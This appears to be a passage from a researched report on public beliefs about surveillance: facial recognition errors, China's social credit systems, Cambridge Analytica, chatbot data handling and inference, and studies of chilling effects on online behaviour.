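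More cases followed that autumn. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges in her complaint that police in North Dakota, hundreds of miles away, relied on a facial recognition match without corroborating it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticises the Jacksonville police for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

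In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint says the police department's own policy treated face recognition matches only as leads, in which case the detective ignored a sound rule.

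The dozen known cases are few compared with the arrests that facial recognition has helped police make, which Britain's home secretary puts at 1,700 in London alone. But there may be more cases, because defendants who never learn that police used the software have no reason to blame it.

### Does it still work worse for some groups?

The 49% in the ICO survey who suspected this were right. Ritchie and Gray write on the University of Reading blog that the systems now used in Britain, the United States and some other countries are no longer less accurate for non-white faces. They say leading algorithms in NIST's tests have false positive rates below 0.5% for non-white faces, though these are still slightly higher than for white faces.

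Facial recognition can produce far more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. Grother showed that one algorithm returned a false match in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, against about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men, though the gap varied widely between algorithms. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's one-to-one tests also still show differences between groups.

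British police had the problem too. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the algorithm the police used to search their national database. At one setting, the algorithm returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Someone who has heard that the best algorithms are nearly unbiased could easily assume that the police use one.

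### Where the technology has caught up with the fear

A stranger with a picture of someone may now be able to identify them if they have photos online. Websites such as PimEyes let anyone search the internet for a face. In 2024, two Harvard students connected camera-equipped glasses to PimEyes and other tools, and showed that they could find the names, and sometimes the addresses, of people they passed.

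Governments are also expanding their use of facial recognition. All 43 police forces in England and Wales can search for faces in recorded images, and 13 also scan crowds live. The government plans to increase the number of vans with live cameras from 10 to 50 and has pledged £26 million for a national system, according to the University of Reading article.

In 2025, US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search for them in government databases. This is close to how films show facial recognition, since an officer can point a phone at someone in the street and get their name and immigration status. But 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different names for the same woman. It had earlier reported a congressman's account that officials considered a match definitive even if a birth certificate contradicted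 it. If that account is accurate, the belief that facial recognition makes no mistakes was most dangerous among the officers using the app.

### Does China give every citizen a score?

In the familiar account of China's social credit system, an AI watches everything people do and turns it into a single score. A low score stops them from travelling, borrowing or getting a good job. There is little survey evidence on how many people outside China believe this, but politicians and journalists have repeated it for years. In a 2018 speech, US Vice President Mike Pence described an "Orwellian" system built around a "social credit score".

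The State Council's 2014 planning outline, China's main policy document on social credit, set out plans up to 2020 for making government, businesses, society and the courts more trustworthy. It called for agencies to keep and share records on people and companies, but did not propose a score for every citizen. Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, describes a collection of loosely related projects, many using fairly crude technology. Daum (2019), in *Untrustworthy*, argues that foreign accounts combined these projects into a single system that did not exist.

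At least four different things commonly go by the name.

| System | Who it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | People and companies that fail to obey a court judgment, usually to pay a debt | Stops them from buying flights, high-speed train tickets and some luxuries |
| Company compliance records | Registered businesses | Lets agencies share records of violations, and includes grades such as the tax authority's |
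| Local pilots | Residents of some towns and cities | Adds or removes points for conduct, mostly in return for small benefits |
| Private scores, such as Sesame Credit | Customers who sign up | Scores them from 350 to 950, and offers benefits such as renting without a deposit |

The court blacklist is the harshest of the four for individuals. Chinese authorities said they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by the end of 2018, though one person could account for many attempts. The Financial Times reported that about 8.5 million people, or around 0.6% of the population, were on the list in late 2023. The blacklist doesn't score people, and they get on it through a court case rather than by being filmed jaywalking.

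The list can still be unjust. The journalist Liu Hu, who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and later found he could not buy a plane ticket. People who picture an all-seeing computer may overlook the simpler danger that a court serving the government can decide who goes on the list.

Most of the records concern companies. Every Chinese business has an identification number called a "unified social credit code", a name that sounds like a rating. Businesses are also graded, and a bad grade can bring more inspections or exclude a company from public contracts.

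The local pilots came closest to the popular story of citizen scoring. Rongcheng, a city on the east coast, started residents at 1,000 points and graded them from AAA to D, but later made its scheme voluntary. An earlier scheme in Suining county drew criticism even from Chinese state media, which compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation. These schemes relied mostly on officials recording good and bad deeds rather than on automated surveillance.

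The three-digit number in the story comes from Sesame Credit, which the technology company now called Ant Group launched in 2015. For a time, Sesame Credit used data from the court blacklist. But the central bank never gave the company a licence to run a general consumer credit bureau, and Sesame Credit works more like a loyalty scheme than a government file.

Since then, policy has moved further from the popular version. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies that they needed a legal basis for collecting credit information and punishing people with it. The government published a draft social credit law in 2022 and issued 23 measures for improving the system in March 2025. None of these documents introduces a national score for individuals. Banks' records of late payments are another separate system and look much like credit files elsewhere. At the end of 2025 the central bank announced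 that it would hide late payments of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in these records for people who cleared the debt by March 31, 2026.

### What do people in China think?

Kostka (2019), in *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, surveyed 2,209 internet users in China. About 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Around 80% used a private system such as Sesame Credit, but only 7% said they were in one run by a local government. Respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government, so the approval figure is probably too high.

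Some of that approval also depended on people knowing little about the system. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) found in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* that students became less supportive when they learned that the government could use the system for repression. Some people in China therefore seem to have underrated what the system could do, even though people outside the country tend to overrate it.

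China's most severe surveillance is largely separate from social credit, so someone who has heard only of the imaginary citizen score doesn't know about it. In Xinjiang, police used a platform that combined data from checkpoints, phones and home visits to pick out people for investigation, most of them from Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the police's app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or avoided the front door.

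### Did Cambridge Analytica's profiles swing elections?

Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of the 2018 congressional hearings, said it could predict people's personalities and choose political messages to suit them. Many people concluded that this had decided the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum, though polls have rarely tested how many. Hinds, Williams and Joinson (2020) interviewed 30 Facebook users for *"It wouldn't happen to me"*, and many thought they were immune to such targeting. People can therefore believe that psychological ads work on voters in general but not on themselves.

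The ICO spent more than three years investigating how political campaigns used personal data. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff doubted that the predictions were reliable. Denham also found that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

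The ICO investigated how data was used and did not measure whether any ad changed a vote. But its findings removed most of the reason to think Cambridge Analytica had an unusually powerful method. The company's executives had also admitted to The New York Times in 2017 that they never used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. They had used them earlier for Ted Cruz, who lost the nomination to Trump.

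### Does personality targeting work at all?

The best evidence that psychological targeting can change behaviour is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). In one experiment, Facebook users saw an ad for beauty products written for either extroverts or introverts. People whose ad matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy something.

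The effect looks smaller in absolute terms. The ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching added about one purchase for every 20,000 people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) also pointed out that Facebook's software selects who sees an ad within each target group, so the people who saw the matched ads may have differed in other ways.

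Votes are harder to change than shampoo purchases. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on calls, visits, mail and other campaign contact. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so even a tiny effect might have mattered. But that is equally true of everything else in the campaign, and the narrow margin is not evidence that the profiles had such an effect.

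Language models have made it cheap to write a different message for every voter, removing one practical obstacle to Cambridge Analytica's idea. Experiments on whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive have had mixed results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's personalities were more persuasive than other messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested GPT-4's political messages on 8,587 people and found that tailoring them to a person's characteristics made no significant difference. In a study of online debates by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it was given facts about the person it was debating, such as their age and politics. Without those facts, it did about as well as the humans.

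The largest of these experiments suggests that personal data is a minor part of the danger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to offer a lot of information, made a much larger difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When chatbots change political opinions, they seem to do it mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false, so guarding personality data would give voters little protection.

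### Who exaggerated?

Like Cox Media Group, Cambridge Analytica exaggerated its capabilities in its sales pitch to impress customers. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The claim became a scandal when a wider public took it literally.

The company's critics had little reason to question the claim. Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the company, said he had helped build a psychological weapon. Opponents of Trump and Brexit also had reason to favor the explanation that voters had been manipulated. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's account of its own power but presents that power as harmful. Wylie was still right about the misuse of Facebook data, and without him the ICO might have had much less to investigate.

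In China's case, no company was behind the idea of a single score. Chinese officials wrote grand slogans about trustworthy people going wherever they liked and untrustworthy people being unable to take a step, and foreign journalists and politicians treated these as descriptions of a working system. Reporters also illustrated government plans with Sesame Credit's numbers and Rongcheng's points, which made it easy to mistake the three for one system. The foreign press deserves most of the blame, since the policy documents were public and scholars such as Daum were already explaining them.

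Sellers and police did more than the press to make a facial recognition match seem like proof. Clearview AI, which sells searches of faces collected from the web, told police forces that a test had found its software 100% accurate. Newspapers have widely covered wrongful arrests that followed false matches, which may be one reason the British public is more sceptical of a match than some American detectives have been.

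## What do people think chatbots know about them?

Many people think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. That belief makes it harder for them to understand what happens to what they type and how much a language model can infer from it. Viral posts have accused Google and Meta of feeding everyone's private messages to AI, but the evidence does not support that claim. Meta does, however, use what people tell its AI assistant to choose ads. In one experiment, people were only slightly better than chance at judging which personal details a model could infer from ordinary writing.

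### A database, a script or a person

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Punya Mishra analysed the full data in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. The other 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users chose it about as often (27%).

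That marking is slightly harsh, because many chatbots can now search the web, and someone who has watched one list its sources has reason to say that it looks things up. Even then, the model writes new text from what it finds and can get it wrong. Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust those answers too much. The belief also matters for privacy. A database holds only what somebody has put into it, so if chatbots worked that way, people could keep a secret by not typing it.

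For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about how it handled their messages. Four treated the process as more or less magic. Eight imagined a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single model that produces one word after another.

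The participants also disagreed about what happened to their messages afterwards. Eight thought the company used them only to judge whether an answer had been good. Ten thought the messages became training data, though two of these believed they trained a private model that only they would use. People in the first group had trouble imagining that ChatGPT might repeat their details to a stranger, which can happen because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. One participant had seen something similar when he typed a classmate's name and the coding assistant Copilot filled in the classmate's school ID number.

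### Six places a sentence can go

Much of the confusion comes from treating everything a company does with a chat as "learning". Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she has diabetes. That sentence could end up in six places:

1. **The current conversation.** Each time Anna sends a message, the software gives the model the relevant earlier messages too. The model uses them to answer, but it does not change, and nobody else's chat is affected.
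2. **Saved memory.** The service may store a note in Anna's account, such as "has diabetes", and give it to the model in later chats.
3. **Stored logs.** The company keeps a copy of the conversation so that Anna can reopen it, and may keep it for a while after she deletes it.
4. **Human review.** Employees or contractors may read the conversation to check for abuse or to judge the answers.
5. **Training.** The company may add the conversation to the data for a later model, which many people will use.
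6. **Ads.** The company may use the topic to choose ads for Anna, without training the chatbot on anything she wrote.

Saved memory has changed which beliefs about chatbots are wrong. One participant in the 2023 interviews disliked sharing her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the model the chatbot had trained for her. No such model existed, but today, if memory is switched on, a friend who borrows an account can affect the answers its owner gets later.

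It has become riskier to believe that a chatbot forgets everything when you open a new chat. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Several held this belief. Others thought that memory was a form of training and feared that their details would reach other users. Some said they had no idea how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. The researcher's answer fits the point in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated the person is.

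*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health details in ChatGPT's memory, states that most users assume a sensitive disclosure stays within one chat. Interviews with a few dozen people can't show that most users believe this, but the mistake is easy to make. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), another audit, found that ChatGPT controlled what went into memory far more than its users did. A user could therefore have a note about diabetes in their account without having asked for one.

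### What the companies' policies say

The main companies differ most on ads. This table covers personal accounts, since businesses usually get stricter terms.

| Assistant | Does the company train on users' chats? | Does it use chats to choose ads? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, though OpenAI says it does not share chats with advertisers |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Google said in 2026 that it did not currently do so |
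| Meta AI | It may, and in 2025 it gave no clear way to opt out | Yes, since December 2025 |
| Claude | Since September 2025, if the user's settings allow it | Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. This default applies to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business and education plans by default.

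People may still read a user's chats after the user opts out of training. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says authorised staff may look at conversations to provide support or handle legal matters. When Google's Keep Activity setting is off, Google still uses chats to answer people and to protect itself and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Notebookcheck reports that Google also keeps these chats for 72 hours, and keeps any that reviewers have read for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the account before reviewers see them, which partly protects the user's identity but also means the user can't delete the reviewed chats.

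Other companies have exceptions too. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that Anthropic could keep safety-flagged chats for up to seven years, and that xAI could not remove data from Grok once a model had learned from it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, reports that Meta lacked a clear opt-out, and that until September 2025 Anthropic promised to train only on chats from users who had explicitly agreed.

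Few people seem to know about these controls. In the 2023 interviews, 14 of the 19 participants did not know that they could opt out of training. The easier way to opt out also turned off chat history, which deterred several of them. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but not everyone who sees the option uses it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes students who had the option in front of them. Four opted out, though one of them doubted that it would work. Five left training on, including one who had meant to opt out until they read the description of the setting.

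### Does Gmail train Gemini?

On November 19, 2025, an X user warned that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" everyone to letting AI train on their messages and attachments. The post told people to turn off Gmail's "smart features" in two places. Two days later Gmail replied that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. PhoneArena's *Google sets the record straight on Gmail data and Gemini* quotes both posts.

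The security company Malwarebytes, which had repeated the claim, corrected its article. It explained that Google had reworded and moved the settings, which led "a lot of people (including us)" to the wrong conclusion, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Clarification*. People were right that software was reading their email, since Gmail scans it to filter spam and suggest replies, for example, but that does not mean a model was learning from it.

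There is no sign that the correction was wrong, although it relies largely on Google's own statements. Chrome Unboxed attributes the lasting confusion partly to a class-action privacy lawsuit against Google from the same month. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks policy changes, Google's Gemini notice has said since March 2026 that data from connected apps can help train its models. If someone connects Gmail to Gemini, an email they ask it to summarise may therefore have less protection than one that stays in the inbox.

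### Does Meta AI read every private message?

A message spreading the rumour that "Meta will start reading your DMs on December 16" collected over 100,000 likes on Instagram and Threads, according to BetaNews' *No, Meta is not going to use your DMs to train AI*. A similar post on X had 1.6 million views by the time PolitiFact checked it.

Meta was indeed changing its privacy policy on December 16, 2025, but the change concerned conversations with its AI, not messages between friends. According to Social Media Today, a Meta spokesperson told the fact-checking site Snopes that the company does not train AI on private messages "unless you or someone in the chat chooses to share those messages". WhatsApp users don't have to rely on Meta's statement alone, because end-to-end encryption lets only the participants read a message.

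The exception in Meta's statement matters because a friend can paste Ben's message into Meta AI even if Ben is careful about what he shares with it. People also tend to underestimate bots in group chats. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack users in which many did not realise how much these bots could access, including deleted messages on some services. Most of those who did kept using the bots because they were useful.

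Rumours of this kind often come with a remedy. In 2024 many Facebook users, including some celebrities, posted a "Goodbye, Meta AI" notice that supposedly withdrew their consent. GZERO Media's *Posting this message won't save you from Meta AI* explained that the notice had no effect. In 2025 a WhatsApp message claimed that AI had "access to all chats" unless people turned on a privacy setting. Namibia Fact Check's *Viral WhatsApp message claims AI on the platform is a privacy threat* rated the claim false. People who posted the notice or changed the setting might feel protected and then tell Meta AI something that Meta could use.

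### Did Claude draw on unpublished research?

A harder case arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Many people would suspect that those chats had contributed to the discovery.

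They could have done so in two main ways: a later model could have trained on them, or Anthropic's scientists could have read them. That month, The New York Times reported that Anthropic denied both, saying that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them.

The first half of that answer needs more explanation, because Anthropic's consumer policy has allowed training on some users' chats since September 2025. That half could still be true of the Copenhagen team's chats, depending on their account type, their settings and when they wrote the messages. For instance, training could not be the explanation if the team shared the work after Anthropic finished collecting the model's training data. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the collection dates.

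The suspicion seems better supported than it is because the researchers told Claude about the pattern before Claude found it, just as an ad seems suspicious when it follows a conversation. Both groups could study the viral DNA that contained the pattern, and scientists working on the same question quite often make the same discovery. Still, a match on something so obscure is better evidence than an ad for a holiday. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. That would be a reason to doubt how much credit Claude deserves, but not evidence that anyone used the chats.

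### Chats, ads and a change of owner

Meta did begin using AI conversations to choose ads and posts on December 16, as it had announced in October. News Verifier Africa's *What Meta’s New AI-Feature Means For User Privacy* explains that the company treats the topics of these conversations as one more signal, alongside likes, follows and clicks. As with shopping commands to Alexa, someone who then sees a matching ad may well be right that the conversation caused it.

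Many people don't want their data used that way. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered it more sensitive than the contents of their email but less sensitive than their phone conversations. They also didn't want it used to improve their experience online, especially on social media.

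In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers, matched to the conversation. This is consistent with its assurance that it does not share chats with advertisers, because an advertiser can pay to reach people asking about tents without learning who they are. It is still a big change from 2023, when four of the 19 people interviewed by Zhang, Yao and colleagues said they trusted OpenAI more because they did not think it would sell their data or use it for marketing.

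Ads may also give people more definite theories about what chatbots do with their data. Matching ads made people suspect their phones, but chatbots had offered nothing comparable. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) said it was obvious that Google might use data for ads. With ChatGPT, "there's no visible feedback loop like that", so it didn't feel as if anyone was using the data.

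A company can also sell its users' chats along with the rest of its business. Character.AI, where people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale includes user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s, and users had no say in who would get their conversations.

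### What a model can work out from ordinary text

All the fears so far concern things people have written, but a language model can also infer facts they never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining online about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne and correctly guessed that the person lived there.

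For the main test, the researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled the traits they could infer about each author. They then had nine models guess the same traits. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and least accurate on income (62.5%). It got 86% of locations right, and still got about 55% right after a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect. The researchers estimated that using models cost a hundredth as much as using human readers.

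The 85.5% score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, because the researchers labelled the traits themselves. They drew the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal such things, and tested only traits that they had been fairly sure about. That left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight traits per person, so the score does not mean that GPT-4 could profile 85% of Reddit users. The result was still striking in 2023, because reading people's comments this closely had previously been too slow to do for everyone.

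Later models can identify people as well as guess their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the obvious identifiers from a summary of each person's posts and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so truly anonymous users should be harder to find. In a more difficult test, which involved matching people's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the method found only 2.8% of them when it was set so that 99% of the matches it made were correct.

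Another of their tests used chatbot interviews with 125 scientists about their work, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 who had described past research, and the researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their work. Even so, removing names from a chat, or disconnecting it from an account before review, may not make its author anonymous.

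These experiments show only what models can do. Nobody has shown that a chatbot company routinely works out its users' incomes to sell ads, but a company with the chats already has everything it would need to do so.

### Can people tell what they are giving away?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to read short texts and judge which of eight traits a model could infer from each. Each text had one right answer, which people spotted 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

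The participants also frequently chose traits that the text did not reveal. So people have trouble telling which details reveal a trait, rather than simply underestimating what models can infer.

Some of the participants' supposed mistakes are debatable. The texts were synthetic, and the answer counted as correct was the one a model could infer from them. In one text, the writer says that after turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more". The correct answer was that the writer is a taxi driver, but a participant could reasonably have pictured someone giving friends a lift.

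Wang and colleagues then revealed the trait and asked people to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. In a sample the researchers examined closely, about 60% of the rewrites used paraphrasing, which worked only 37% of the time because it tended to leave the clue in place. Replacing a specific detail with a more general one worked in two thirds of cases. One participant hid a business degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another failed to hide it because they cut different words and left "MBA" in.

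ChatGPT did better, hiding the trait in 50% of its rewrites. That could help someone about to post on a public forum, but not someone who wants to keep the trait from ChatGPT, because they would have to show ChatGPT the original first.

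## Do beliefs about surveillance change trust and behaviour?

People become slightly less comfortable searching and expressing themselves online just after they read about data surveillance. It is less clear that they change their behaviour for long, and hardly any of the evidence concerns the belief that phones eavesdrop. When people hold back from lawful speech or searches because they feel watched, researchers call this a chilling effect. A false belief could chill people as much as a true one, since someone who wrongly thinks a phone is recording has the same reason to keep quiet near it.

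### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

The best causal evidence comes from *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and told them the study was about online news. Over six weeks, participants received 19 notifications, each with a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each pair had a 70% chance of mentioning data surveillance. For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in American states, while its surveillance version covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared how their data might be used.

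Participants then answered questions about the topic. The table compares their answers after surveillance articles with their own answers after ordinary ones.

| Outcome | What participants did | Change after a surveillance article |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel giving their view online | 0.17 points lower |
| Searching | Looked the topic up and pasted a link, or said they did not feel comfortable doing so | Odds of searching 13% lower |
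| Disclosing information | Answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or declined to | Odds of answering 23% lower |

These effects are small. If, hypothetically, 50% of people would search and 90% would answer the personal question after reading an ordinary article, about 47% would search and 87% would answer after reading one about surveillance.

The opinion question measured only stated comfort, while the other two recorded small acts. Participants did these for a university that many of them trusted, however, and in later focus groups some said they held back more in everyday life than they had in the study, so the real effect may be larger.

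The articles made people feel only 0.04 points more watched on a five-point scale, while their comfort with sharing opinions fell about four times as much. Something else in the articles may therefore have contributed to that drop. For example, people who read about women deleting apps might become more cautious because they see others holding back, even if they feel no more watched themselves. The researchers left out two of the 19 topics because the surveillance articles on them had not made people feel more watched.

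### Does more exposure add up?

The results above come from within-person comparisons, which test whether a participant, say Anna, was less comfortable after a surveillance article than after an ordinary one. Festic and colleagues also made between-person comparisons, which test whether Anna, who happened to receive 15 surveillance articles, was less comfortable on average than Ben, who received 11.

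People with more total exposure were not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. They were less comfortable searching, but the evidence for this was fairly weak (p = .031). The researchers concluded that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions and don't necessarily lead to lasting differences between people.

That may be right, but the between-person comparison was too imprecise to show it. Because everyone had the same 70% chance of receiving a surveillance article each time, most people received a similar number, and everyone received at least some. For opinion sharing, the best estimate was that someone who always received surveillance articles would score 0.42 points lower than someone who never did. That is larger than the within-person effect, but the margin of error runs from about 0.93 points lower to 0.09 points higher. Even if each article's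 effect vanished before the next one arrived, people who received more surveillance articles should have had slightly lower average scores, but the comparison could not reliably detect such a small difference.

Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, although people felt more watched by the end. They may have got used to the questions.

### Searches and Wikipedia after the NSA revelations

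Records of what people searched for and read let researchers study behaviour without relying on self-reports. In June 2013, newspapers began revealing mass surveillance of internet use, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries to see whether people avoided sensitive terms afterwards.

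Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Some people may also have moved their searches elsewhere. Festic and colleagues cite a study that found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, began rising in the same month.

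Penney studied page views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 30% in June 2013, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% that month, so only about ten percentage points of the smaller fall need a separate explanation.

Penney also compared the 30 or so articles that people had rated most sensitive with articles on domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about a quarter. Views of the security agency articles fell by 19% or 7%, depending on the method, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

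Penney also suggested that the chill might be permanent, because monthly views of the terrorism articles had been rising before June 2013 and fell afterwards. But this change in trend was statistically significant only when Penney left out the Hamas article. Excluding it was reasonable because its views jumped from about 72,000 in a typical month to 1.2 million during the Gaza war of July 2014. That jump also shows that news can affect reading much more than fear of surveillance does. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so part of the fall may have been interest returning to normal.

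The study later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Penney served as an unpaid expert witness for the foundation. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, called Penney's statistical model "deeply flawed", whether it was applied to the articles together or separately. A brief chilling effect in June 2013 still seems plausible, especially as searches fell too, but the evidence for a permanent one is much weaker.

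Views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps also fell after the US Supreme Court's abortion decision in 2022, according to a study cited in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026). This second case makes the theory more convincing, but any study of a single event relies on an estimate of how many people would have read the articles if the event hadn't happened.

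### What people say they do

Surveys tend to produce much larger numbers. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's recent book, cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which 42% said the scandal had changed their behaviour on Facebook. But that figure includes people who changed their privacy settings, a sensible precaution that doesn't necessarily mean they held back from saying anything. A quarter of the users said they were censoring their posts, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts.

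Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) reports a survey by Penney in which people who knew more about the NSA stories were more likely to say surveillance would make them hold back. In a survey of 898 Swiss internet users, Daoust-Braun and colleagues found that those who noticed data surveillance more, and expected worse consequences from it, generally reported holding back more.

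Neither survey can show that worry causes silence, because people who are cautious about posting may also pay more attention to news about surveillance. People may also find it hard to report accurately how much they hold back, since they rarely keep count of the posts they decide not to write. Daoust-Braun and colleagues note that the effects researchers have found tend to be small.

### Does learning about tracking change anything?

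Teaching people about data collection doesn't seem to frighten them into silence or make them protect themselves. For *Is knowledge power?* (Stubenvoll and Binder, 2024), researchers taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or ways to protect their privacy. They used browser histories as well as the students' answers to see what the students did. Neither kind of teaching significantly changed behaviour, and the students who learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time.

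The Austrian and Swiss results may differ because the studies tested different things. The Swiss participants answered questions about a news story's topic immediately after reading it, whereas the Austrian students learned something general and then went back to browsing. A story about surveillance could make someone hesitate for a few minutes without changing their habits. A study of 500 students could also easily miss an effect as small as the Swiss one.

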